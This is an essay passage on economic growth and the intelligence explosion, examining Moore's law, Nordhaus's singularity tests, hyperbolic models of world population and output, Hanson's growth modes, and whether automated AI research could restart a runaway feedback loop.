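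Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has grown faster still. For the leading language models it has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months, and Epoch AI puts the likely range at four- to sixfold. Developers used better chips, used more of them at once and ran them for longer. The cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year. Training runs lengthened by about 40% a year, which probably cannot go on much longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and that the leading models will reach this limit around 2027. Training compute has grown exponentially and very fast, but its doubling time shows no sign of shortening. Data for the most recent models are thin because several companies no longer publish enough to estimate their training compute well.

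### The researchers behind Moore's law

Improving chips also took more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the percentage growth per researcher. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep density doubling every two. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines across a wide range of other cases.

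Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is over 30 million times as dense as the original, and the next doubling adds over 30 million times as much density as the first one did, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. In absolute terms, each researcher now achieves vastly more than one did in the 1970s. This is a fair criticism of treating exponential growth as natural. But a singularity requires doubling times to shorten, so percentage growth is the relevant measure, and by that measure a growing number of people kept Moore's law going at a roughly constant pace.

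### Computers that help to design computers

Computers did part of this work. Engineers have used software for decades to lay out circuits, simulate them and find errors, and nobody could draw a chip with billions of transistors by hand. Each generation of computers has therefore helped to produce the next, a weak form of the loop that Good described, but this did not cause runaway growth. Bloom and colleagues' figures already include the benefit of this software. Without it, the industry would presumably have needed even more than 18 times as many researchers, or progress would have slowed sooner.

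Such a loop can stay weak if computers speed up only part of the work. Suppose layout and simulation take up half of an engineer's time, and computers become so fast that this half takes no time at all. The engineer now finishes designs twice as quickly, but even faster computers cannot speed up the other half, so the pace stops rising. For the doublings to keep getting shorter, computers would have to take over more and more of the remaining work, including deciding what to try.

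The record of Moore's law is still compatible with a stronger feedback loop producing an explosion. Economists define the returns to research, or r, as the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For chips, effort doubled about every ten years and density about every two, which gives an r of about five. If chips had done all the research, and doubling computing power had doubled the research effort, any r above one would have made progress accelerate. Those conditions never held, because people did the work that software could not, and research effort grew by only about 7% a year.

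The estimate is crude because it attributes all the progress to research, although chip makers also had to build ever more expensive factories, and because it assumes that computing power could replace researchers one for one. The value for chips is also a poor guide to r for AI software, which has to be estimated separately. Still, the estimate explains how computers could help to design computers for decades while the growth rate stayed roughly level and then fell. AI tools that design chips or write code would be evidence of an explosion only if they made each doubling faster than the last, not if they merely allowed engineers to keep up the old pace.

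## Did cheap computing speed up the economy?

As computing became cheaper, the United States saw only about ten years of faster productivity growth, followed by a slowdown, before large AI models arrived in the early 2020s. Computing could have sped up the rest of the economy even without a runaway loop inside the computer industry, because accountants, engineers, shops and banks all came to rely on computers, which were improving quickly.

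Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years, even though a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. Over that half-century, the number of transistors doubled between 26 and 27 times. Income growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years, so it went through just under one and a half doublings in the same period.

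The 2% trend also held as electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet spread. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones observing that many of these inventions also automated part of research, for example by giving scientists better instruments. The long-run growth rate still did not change, so automating part of research did not start the explosion Good predicted.

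### The productivity paradox

In July 1987 the growth economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Stand-Up Economist, *Solow's computer age quote*). About one in four American workers used a computer at the time, and about one in two did by the late 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that computers' share of US real equipment investment rose from almost zero in 1975 to more than 27% in 1996, while productivity growth stayed flat by historical standards.

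Economists called this the productivity paradox. One explanation, reviewed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998), is that computers were not really everywhere, because they made up a small share of output and of the capital stock. The 27% figure is compatible with this because it counts new equipment and adjusts for how much better computers had become, whereas the capital stock includes every building and machine already in place. Computers also lose value quickly, so their total value stays small even when companies keep buying them. They made up 0.7% of the value of US private fixed assets in 1990 and 0.5% in 2012.

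Productivity growth picked up a few years after Solow's remark. US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, by nearly 3% a year from about 1995 to 2004, and by about 1.3% a year over the next decade. Most accounts attribute much of the rise to computers, both through the industry that made them and through the businesses that learned to use them. Over the ten years of faster growth, the cost of computing fell several hundredfold, and output per hour ended up about 14% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

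Even after it sped up, growth was no higher than the US rate of the 1950s and 1960s. The later slowdown roughly coincided with slower progress in main processors, which may explain part of it. But the price of computing was still falling faster than that of almost anything else companies bought.

### A model of an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus, who compiled the long series on computing costs, asked what would have to be true for computing to make the whole economy accelerate. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015), he built a growth model and derived tests from it. He replaced two of the tests in a revised draft (Nordhaus 2017), and a journal later published the article (Nordhaus 2021).

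The model has two inputs. One is information capital, K, which includes computers and software. The other is labour, L, into which the model folds every other input that grows slowly. A is the amount of work that each unit of information capital can do, and it rises at a constant rate h. Output is

Y = F(A·K, L)

People save a fixed fraction s of output and invest it in more K. Output then grows at the rate

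g(Y) = α · [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) · g(L)

where g means "the growth rate of" and α is the percentage by which output rises when A·K rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, α equals information capital's share of national income.

This formula shows how huge gains in computing can have a modest effect on economic growth. If computers earn 2% of income and their effective quantity grows by 40% a year, they add 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. That would be a large part of the usual 2% growth rate, but growth would not accelerate unless computers' share of income or their own growth rate rose.

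Whether α rises depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to other inputs and σ is 1.25, companies use about 12.5% more computing relative to those inputs, so computing's share of costs rises. If σ is 0.75, they use only about 7.5% more, so computing's share falls.

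The model therefore has three possible outcomes:

- If σ is below one, α falls toward zero and output eventually grows only as fast as labour. Income per person stops growing, however good computers become.
- If σ is exactly one, α stays fixed and growth settles at a constant rate, g(L) + h · α/(1 − α).
- If σ is above one, α rises toward one and growth keeps accelerating.

When α approaches one, labour no longer limits output, and output becomes proportional to A·K. Information capital then produces more information capital, and each unit is better than the last. Ignoring wear and tear, the growth rate becomes h + s·c·A, where c is a constant. The growth rate keeps rising because A grows exponentially. If h is 10% a year, the s·c·A term doubles about every seven years.

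Output stays finite at every date, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. It is closer to the "double" exponential growth Kurzweil described. Good's loop is also missing, because A improves at a constant rate and smarter machines never speed up invention. The acceleration comes entirely from replacing a slow-growing input with one the economy can produce.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labour, h at 10% and σ at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Capital's share of income approached 100%, but wage growth also accelerated, reaching 200% a year in year 80, because labour received a shrinking share of an enormous and rapidly growing total.

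He also considered whether consumers could speed up growth by shifting their spending toward products that improve quickly. Such a shift could raise growth no higher than the rate of the fastest-improving industry, so it could not produce a singularity. In US data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929, the products whose prices fell fastest instead tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

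### What the tests found

Nordhaus treated output growth above 20% a year as a singularity. The table gives the six tests in the 2017 version, which use US data, most of which ends between 2012 and 2015.

| Measure | Prediction if a singularity is approaching | US data | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | above one | close to one | ambiguous | none |
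| Productivity growth | rising | peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | negative | none |
| Capital's share of income | rising toward 100% | up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | positive | about 2100 |
| Capital relative to output | rising ever faster | falling slowly since 1960 | negative | none |
| Information capital's share of all capital | rising toward 100% | rising slowly | positive | over 100 years away |
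| Productivity growth outside information technology | rising | no broad acceleration | negative | none |

The two dates come from extending recent trends in a straight line. In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. The actual share was about 40%, and if it kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus called this kind of projection "primitive", and the dates are best read as a sign of how slowly the measures were moving.

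Even the two positive results are weak. Capital's share of income includes housing, mineral royalties and part of what self-employed people earn, so Nordhaus treated the measured rise as an upper limit. Computers don't seem to have caused the rise. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) reported that the share of US output paid to computers rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% in the 1990s. It then fell to 2% over the next 25 years because prices fell faster than quantities rose, as we would expect if σ is below one.

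The evidence on information capital is also mixed. Software rose from 0.7% of private capital in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, and research and development rose from 2.8% to 3.6%, but information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7%. Whether growth explodes depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between information capital and other inputs, which is one of the hardest quantities to measure. Nordhaus found that σ was probably above one, though perhaps below one for equipment since 2000.

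The 2015 draft used two other tests instead of those on elasticity and on productivity outside information technology. If a singularity were approaching, capital goods should have been getting cheaper relative to wages at an increasing pace, and real wages should have been rising faster. Capital goods became cheaper by 1.5% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012. Wage growth also slowed.

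Robin Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, took that draft to show that the model had clearly failed. Four of its six predictions had the wrong sign, and the other two implied a wait of a century or more. Hanson added that the best estimates of σ between capital and labour were below one, a firmer claim than Nordhaus made. He praised the paper for setting a good standard. He didn't conclude that a singularity was impossible, and he asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better.

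### Could the tests miss a break?

In an online discussion of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a reader objected that economic data could not give any advance sign of the event that matters, AI improving itself very quickly. If that begins only once AI crosses some threshold, the economy will look normal until then.

A strong objection to using the tests against Good's prediction is that Nordhaus estimated σ from decades in which nearly every computer needed a person to direct it. A machine that needs nobody could replace labour far more easily. Nordhaus illustrated the difference with airline pilots. Cutting a crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. Past data on the first kind of change are little help in predicting the effects of the second.

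The objection is weaker against slower versions of the prediction. If AI had to spread through factories, power stations and data centres before growth took off, investment would shift toward information capital years beforehand, and the tests could detect that shift. They would give much less warning of a jump that happened mainly in software.

By Nordhaus's own reasoning, the productivity test is also a late indicator. He wrote that the acceleration in his simulation becomes "quite apparent" only when capital's share passes 80%. With capital's share near 40%, flat productivity is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than it first appears.

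The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) rebuilds the tests with current data. It keeps Nordhaus's measures of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital, and adds others such as interest rates and electricity generation. It leaves out σ and unmeasured productivity because nobody produces regular, reliable estimates of them.

The Lab also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear whether an explosion would raise or lower it. The ratio could fall if more productive machines raised the output from each unit of capital. Nordhaus's model supports this criticism, because once output is proportional to A·K, output per unit of K rises with A. Even when capital is measured by the work it can do, as Nordhaus tried to measure it, its ratio to output rises for a time and then levels off. His negative result on this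 test should therefore count for little.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), using data to May 2026, rated seven of twelve indicators as showing no evidence of explosive growth, three as showing mild evidence and two as showing strong evidence. An update on 1 July moved real interest rates from no evidence to mild evidence. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain) remained in the "no evidence" group. The Lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

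To rate an indicator, the Lab simulates where it might be now if it had shown only ordinary fluctuations around its 2010 level. An actual value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild. An old trend can therefore earn a strong rating just by continuing, without any recent break. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, are long upward trends. Even if all twelve indicators had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, two or three would be expected to rate mild or higher by chance.

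The new data are therefore largely consistent with Nordhaus's findings. The measures that were rising slowly in 2015 have kept rising, but productivity has not risen with them.

### Why was the response so weak?

One explanation is that companies needed decades to reorganise. Paul David (1990) compared computers with electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central shaft through belts, so its layout had to follow the shaft. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the building around the work. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still provided less than 5% of American factories' mechanical power in 1899. Their share reached about half around 1920,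 and manufacturing productivity surged in the following decade.

David's account fits the first part of the computer's history well. He published it five years before productivity picked up, and the rise came about 25 years after the first microprocessor. But delay does not explain why the rise ended after ten years, when companies had better computers and more experience with them. Anyone who thinks the main benefits of computing are still to come has to explain why this earlier rise came and then ended.

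Another explanation is that productivity rose in ways the statistics don't measure. National accounts value goods at their market price, so a free map, search engine or encyclopaedia adds almost nothing to measured output. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that this hid much of what Silicon Valley had achieved.

In a 2015 draft, Nordhaus estimated how much the statistics could understate productivity growth. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, and if better computers help an airline fill its planes, the gain appears in the airline's output. The understatement should therefore be mainly in the information technology that consumers buy, which is about 2.5% of US output. If the statistics understate productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, which Nordhaus considered an upper limit, they understate total productivity growth by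 0.25 points a year.

The other check uses the value of people's time. Nordhaus supposed that adults spend half an hour a day online for personal purposes and that each hour is worth $9 more than what they would otherwise be doing. For 245 million adults, this comes to about $400 billion a year, or 2.2% of output in 2015. If the benefit grew from nothing in 1995, the statistics missed about 0.1 points of growth a year. (The draft gives 0.025 and 0.04 points for the two checks, but its own assumptions lead to the larger figures used here.)

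Measured productivity growth fell by about 1.5 percentage points after 2004, so even the larger estimate explains only a sixth of the fall. Official figures also missed much of the value of earlier inventions such as anaesthetics, indoor plumbing and antibiotics, which were worth far more to people than they paid for them. The value that the figures miss could hide an acceleration only if it were growing faster than it did in the past.

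The same problem now applies to AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in benefits from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. This is about half a percent of US output. Even if all of it appeared after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, which is far too little to hide an explosion in growth.

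Noah Smith, an economics writer, offered a different explanation in Noahpinion in November 2026. A technology may improve smoothly for years but have little effect until it becomes good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity then rises very quickly where people adopt it, but soon levels off. Smith cites research that found this pattern with electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls such episodes "little local Singularities".

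These bursts could disappear in national figures if industries adopt a technology at different times. Suppose it raises an industry's productivity by 20% in a single year, and industries making up a tenth of the economy adopt it each year. The economy as a whole then gains only 2% a year for ten years, after which the gains stop. The Atlantic cable also gave the cotton trade a large, one-time gain.

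Smith's explanation is more convincing than delay alone because it accounts for both the productivity rise of 1995 to 2004 and its end. The two are compatible, since reorganisation could determine when each industry's burst begins. If AI became good enough for most industries at about the same time, however, their bursts would overlap and national output could jump. For growth to keep accelerating after that, new bursts would have to come more often or be larger.

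Steady growth may have depended on computing. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling in many fields, so without new technologies growth might have dropped well below 2%. Jones suggested in his San Francisco talk that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may each have kept the trend going. On this view, the economy grew faster than it would have without cheap computing. Nobody can observe that alternative, but the idea fits Nordhaus's model, in which an input with a 2% share can supply a large part of normal growth. It also fits the decline in total factor productivity growth since the 1950s.

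Jones's pessimistic case for AI is another fifty years of 2% growth. He expects tasks that machines cannot yet do to hold back output for some time, but he thinks AI will change the economy profoundly over about 25 years.

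## Is human history one accelerating curve?

US income per person has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but world economic growth has sped up enormously over thousands of years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) estimates that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. World output may have followed a single accelerating curve, in which case we may now be on its steep part. Or the growth rate may have jumped a few times, when people took up farming and later industry, and stayed fairly steady in between. In that case, AI could bring the next jump.

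### More people, more ideas

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, covering the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a formula to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is very close to one, so growth is almost exactly hyperbolic, and each doubling takes half of the time left before the population becomes infinite. In the formula, that happens at t = 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026.

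The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades, world population exceeded the predictions of a formula that many people took as a joke. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. It quickly fell behind after that, and when the doomsday date arrived last month, the world had a little over eight billion people.

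Von Foerster's group offered only a loose explanation, that people who can communicate gain from greater numbers. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into an economic model. He assumed that technology limits population. When a better technique raised income above subsistence, more children survived, and the population grew until income fell back. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size. Finding an idea takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a larger population produces more ideas and everyone can use all of them.

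With the amount of land fixed, output is

Y = A · P^α

where A is the level of technology, P is population and α is below one because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is A · P^(α−1). If it stays at subsistence, population has to grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Kremer suggests that land's share, 1 − α, might be about a third, so a 1% improvement in technology would support about 3% more people. If technology grows at the rate g · P, because more people have more ideas, then

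growth rate of P = g/(1 − α) · P

The population growth rate is proportional to population itself, so growth is hyperbolic. If ideas become harder to find, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, the growth rate still rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, and the formula still reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted growth rate at zero population was close to zero, as the model requires. He got similar results from three other sets of estimates. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change. There are only a handful of such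 societies, and more land may also have meant more plants and animals worth domesticating, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

### Why growth left the curve

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Kremer's full model predicts such a fall. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so income gradually rises above subsistence as technological progress speeds up. Once income is high enough, people start having fewer children. Prosperity therefore caused this shortfall in growth, unlike earlier ones, which came from disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

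It broke one link in the loop. More people still led to more ideas, and more ideas to more output, but more output no longer led to more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this one change can explain both ten thousand years of acceleration and the steady income growth of the past 150 years. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded, then even steady growth requires more and more researchers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that, on that view, the absence of any rise in growth since 1880 is unsurprising.

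US data fit this account less well. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. One possible explanation is that Americans use ideas from the whole world, and that a rising share of people went into research, as happened in the chip industry. That share cannot rise forever, so if the account is right, growth should eventually slow unless something other than people starts producing ideas.

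### A date for world output

Because the gains from technology now go mostly into income and not into population, Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His equation is roughly

growth rate of y = s · y^B + δ + random shocks

where y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If it is above zero, output tends toward infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving δ and the shocks aside, this means that an economy twice as large grows about 46% faster.

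The shocks also affect later growth, since an epidemic that delays an invention delays whatever people would have built on it. When Roodman simulated history from 10,000 BC, output exploded by 3000 BC in one run and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from the 2019 level, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that it never happens is 1 in 10^69. Such probabilities mean little, because they assume the equation is right. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted a different accelerating curve and got 2052, give or take ten years.

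On the smooth version of Roodman's curve, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left until 2047. With 21 years left, output should be growing by almost 9% a year, but it is growing by about 3%.

Roodman himself found that the model fits the data poorly. He fitted it only to data up to a certain year, simulated later output, and compared the simulations with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, and all four values since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly. The nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, which favours separate revolutions over a single curve, and growth in recent decades looks too slow for the curve.

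He doesn't expect infinite output, because new techniques take time to spread and the delays alone would prevent it. In one simulation he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinities as a sign that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion if the long-run pattern continues.

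His case for taking the curve seriously is theoretical. In the standard growth model, which Solow developed in the 1950s, growth is steady because the model assumes, without explaining why, that technology improves at a fixed rate. If people instead invest part of output in technology, as they do in machines and skills, growth can accelerate. Start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If one generation adds one unit to each input, twice the workers, machines and skills with technology twice as good produce four times the output. The next generation can then invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. Output has grown fourfold and then ninefold. This simple example assumes that doubling the investment in research produces twice as much new technology, but it shows that acceleration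 needs no special assumption about computers or AI.

### How much do the ancient figures show?

These studies are less independent than they appear. DeLong (1998) built a history of world output on Kremer's population figures, and Robin Hanson later used DeLong's history. Roodman's series has the same figure of about 4 million people for 10,000 BC. If the shared figures are wrong, several curves can fit them well and still be wrong.

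In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that there is very little support for a hyperbolic trend before the industrial revolution, and that a single large transition around that time fits the evidence at least as well. Archaeological data, which he thought better grounded, were if anything slightly at odds with a hyperbolic trend. He also suspected that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth in farming societies.

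An error in a single population estimate could remove the acceleration. In Kremer's table, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth speeds up from 0.037% a year to 0.061%. If the population in AD 1 was actually 255 million, one and a half times the estimate, growth slowed from 0.042% a year to 0.034%. Nobody knows the population of AD 1 well enough to rule this out. In the discussion that followed his essay, Garfinkel reported fitting the growth rate to a power of population using only data up to 1700. The exponent was between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes 0, which corresponds to exponential growth.

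A commenter on the essay accepted most of this but argued that discarding the figures for AD 1 to 1500 also removes evidence against the single curve, since growth in that period was slower than the curve predicts. The data since 1500 are better, and growth clearly accelerated over that period. The commenter added that a model with several separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. These are good points, but one drawn-out industrial revolution would also produce acceleration after 1500. Because the better data cover only one such episode, they cannot show whether the acceleration before it was smooth.

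### Kurzweil's milestones

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted milestones in the history of life and technology rather than population figures. They include the first cells, the first mammals, farming, printing and the computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, the other shows the time until the next event, and both are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between events shrinks toward zero closer to the present.

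Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled lists of milestones himself, objected that the choice of events favours recent ones. People know far more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age, and they consider recent inventions more important. This bias can produce the whole pattern. If someone lists one event each from a million years ago, 100,000 years ago, 10,000 years ago, and so on down to ten, the gap after each event is 90% of its age. The points then form a straight line, whatever happened in between.

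Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists drawn up by different people, many of whom had no interest in a singularity. The agreement between the lists makes deliberate selection unlikely, but it doesn't correct for a bias that all the list-makers share.

Modis also argued that growth of this kind usually turns into an S-curve. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate shrinks in proportion to the room left below a ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its original rate, so the early part is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. At the halfway point, the rate has fallen by half. World population grew faster than exponentially until the 1960s, then slowed in roughly this way. But Kurzweil expected a new technology to take over whenever an old one reached its limits. A chain of S-curves can keep climbing as long as new ones arrive, though we can't tell from the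 shape of past growth whether they will.

In 2021 Modis estimated that the trend implied about five milestones in the previous twenty years, each as important as the transistor or nuclear energy, but he could find none. This is a fair test of the chart, but it relies on the same kind of judgement that he criticised. It also came before ChatGPT, and people could easily disagree about whether AI since then counts as no milestones, one or several.

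### A series of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) offers the most developed alternative to a single curve. He models two million years of world output as a few exponential processes. Each starts as a tiny part of the existing economy, grows at its own constant rate, and eventually becomes large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole economy. The table's last column is calculated from his doubling times.

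| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up on the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | none |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next growth mode is faster by one of these same three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, output would grow several million-fold in a year. The date when this mode would begin is much less certain. Hanson estimated it in several ways, each assuming that modes last for similar amounts of growth, and got 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. The first two dates had passed before he wrote.

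The forecast of the speed looks precise because three ratios happen to be close together. Two of them compare one human economy with another, but the third compares human output with the size of animal brains, two quantities Hanson admits are not directly comparable. When he fitted a simpler model that adds up four exponentials, the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. Hanson also became more cautious during 2000. In May he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century, but in the abstract of his December version he wrote that the data only "weakly" suggested a new mode.

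Hanson's preferred model fits the past well, with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for a simple hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2004. Much of that advantage may come from having more numbers to adjust. A better test is to fit the models only to figures up to 1900 and see how well they predict growth by 2000. The four-exponential version predicts that output would grow 35-fold and the preferred version predicts 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. The preferred version also fits the present poorly, because output in its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, and the world economy has never grown that fast. Hanson suggested that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition to the new rate. If so, growth should have risen noticeably since 2000, but it has not.

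Roodman observes that a cascade of separate revolutions would also lead to a singularity. If every growth mode were 150 times faster than the last and ended after a similar number of doublings, infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time. The two readings differ more in how much warning we would get. On a single curve, the growth rate should rise visibly for decades before any dramatic change, so the steady growth of recent decades is evidence against that reading. Under Hanson's model, the growth rate stays flat and then changes abruptly, within about five years according to his later post *Testing My Growth Model*, so the same steady growth is almost no evidence either way.

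### Could AI workers restore the loop?

Under either reading, something has to cause the next acceleration. One candidate is a restart of Kremer's loop, which stopped when more output no longer led to more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown in population growth as the cancellation of the singularity, and suggests that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. A company that wants twice as many human scientists has to wait for a generation to grow up and get an education. If AI systems could do the same work, the company would only have to buy more chips. More output would again lead to more minds having ideas, and much faster than population growth did.

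Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make the same argument with growth models and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They acknowledge the dispute over the ancient data but think their reasoning would remain persuasive even if the theory described economic history poorly. Their argument depends on AI substituting for people across most kinds of work, including research, rather than on estimates of the population in AD 1. No earlier revolution tested that condition, because people still did the inventing after the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

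## Why might AI differ from every earlier information technology?

Printing, the telegraph and the computer all helped people do research, but people still had to do it, so the supply of trained people limited how fast new technology appeared. AI that did the research itself might remove this limit. The argument has five steps:

1. Research makes AI better, and until recently people did almost all of that research.
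2. AI systems become able to do all of it, from choosing the questions to training the next system.
3. A company can copy such a system onto every chip it owns and run the copies faster than people think.
4. The copies find ways to run the same AI with less computing, so the same chips hold more researchers.
5. The larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner, unless the difficulty of finding it has grown by more than the workforce has.

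In the chip industry, design software helped engineers, but doubling the speed of a chip did not double the number of engineers. If AI can do the work of the researchers who improve it, the past growth of computing may be a poor guide to what follows.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how large the new workforce might be. Training a leading model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. In early 2025, the chips used to train one could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Eth and Davidson expected this to rise to many millions of copies within a few years. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people were doing some kind of research on AI software in early 2025, and most of them did not work on the most advanced systems.

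A copy of an AI may get much less done than a human researcher. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and at that pace a thousandfold disadvantage would disappear in five years.

Some AI developers take the argument seriously enough to plan around it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop. They add that AI with only human-level abilities could achieve results beyond anything people accomplish if it ran at much larger scale and speed.

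### Faster minds and better minds

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, machines design faster machines, which then design their own successors in less time. In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines, which can think of designs that their predecessors could not. Either could in principle happen without the other. For example, a machine that thought like I. J. Good but a thousand times faster would get through a career's work in a couple of weeks, but it would have no ideas that Good could not have had himself.

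In Yudkowsky's 1996 example, computers take over the research that makes computers faster. This is a pure speed explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds the same example in a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI.

Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers are always proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its predecessor can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next. As evidence, Chalmers wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

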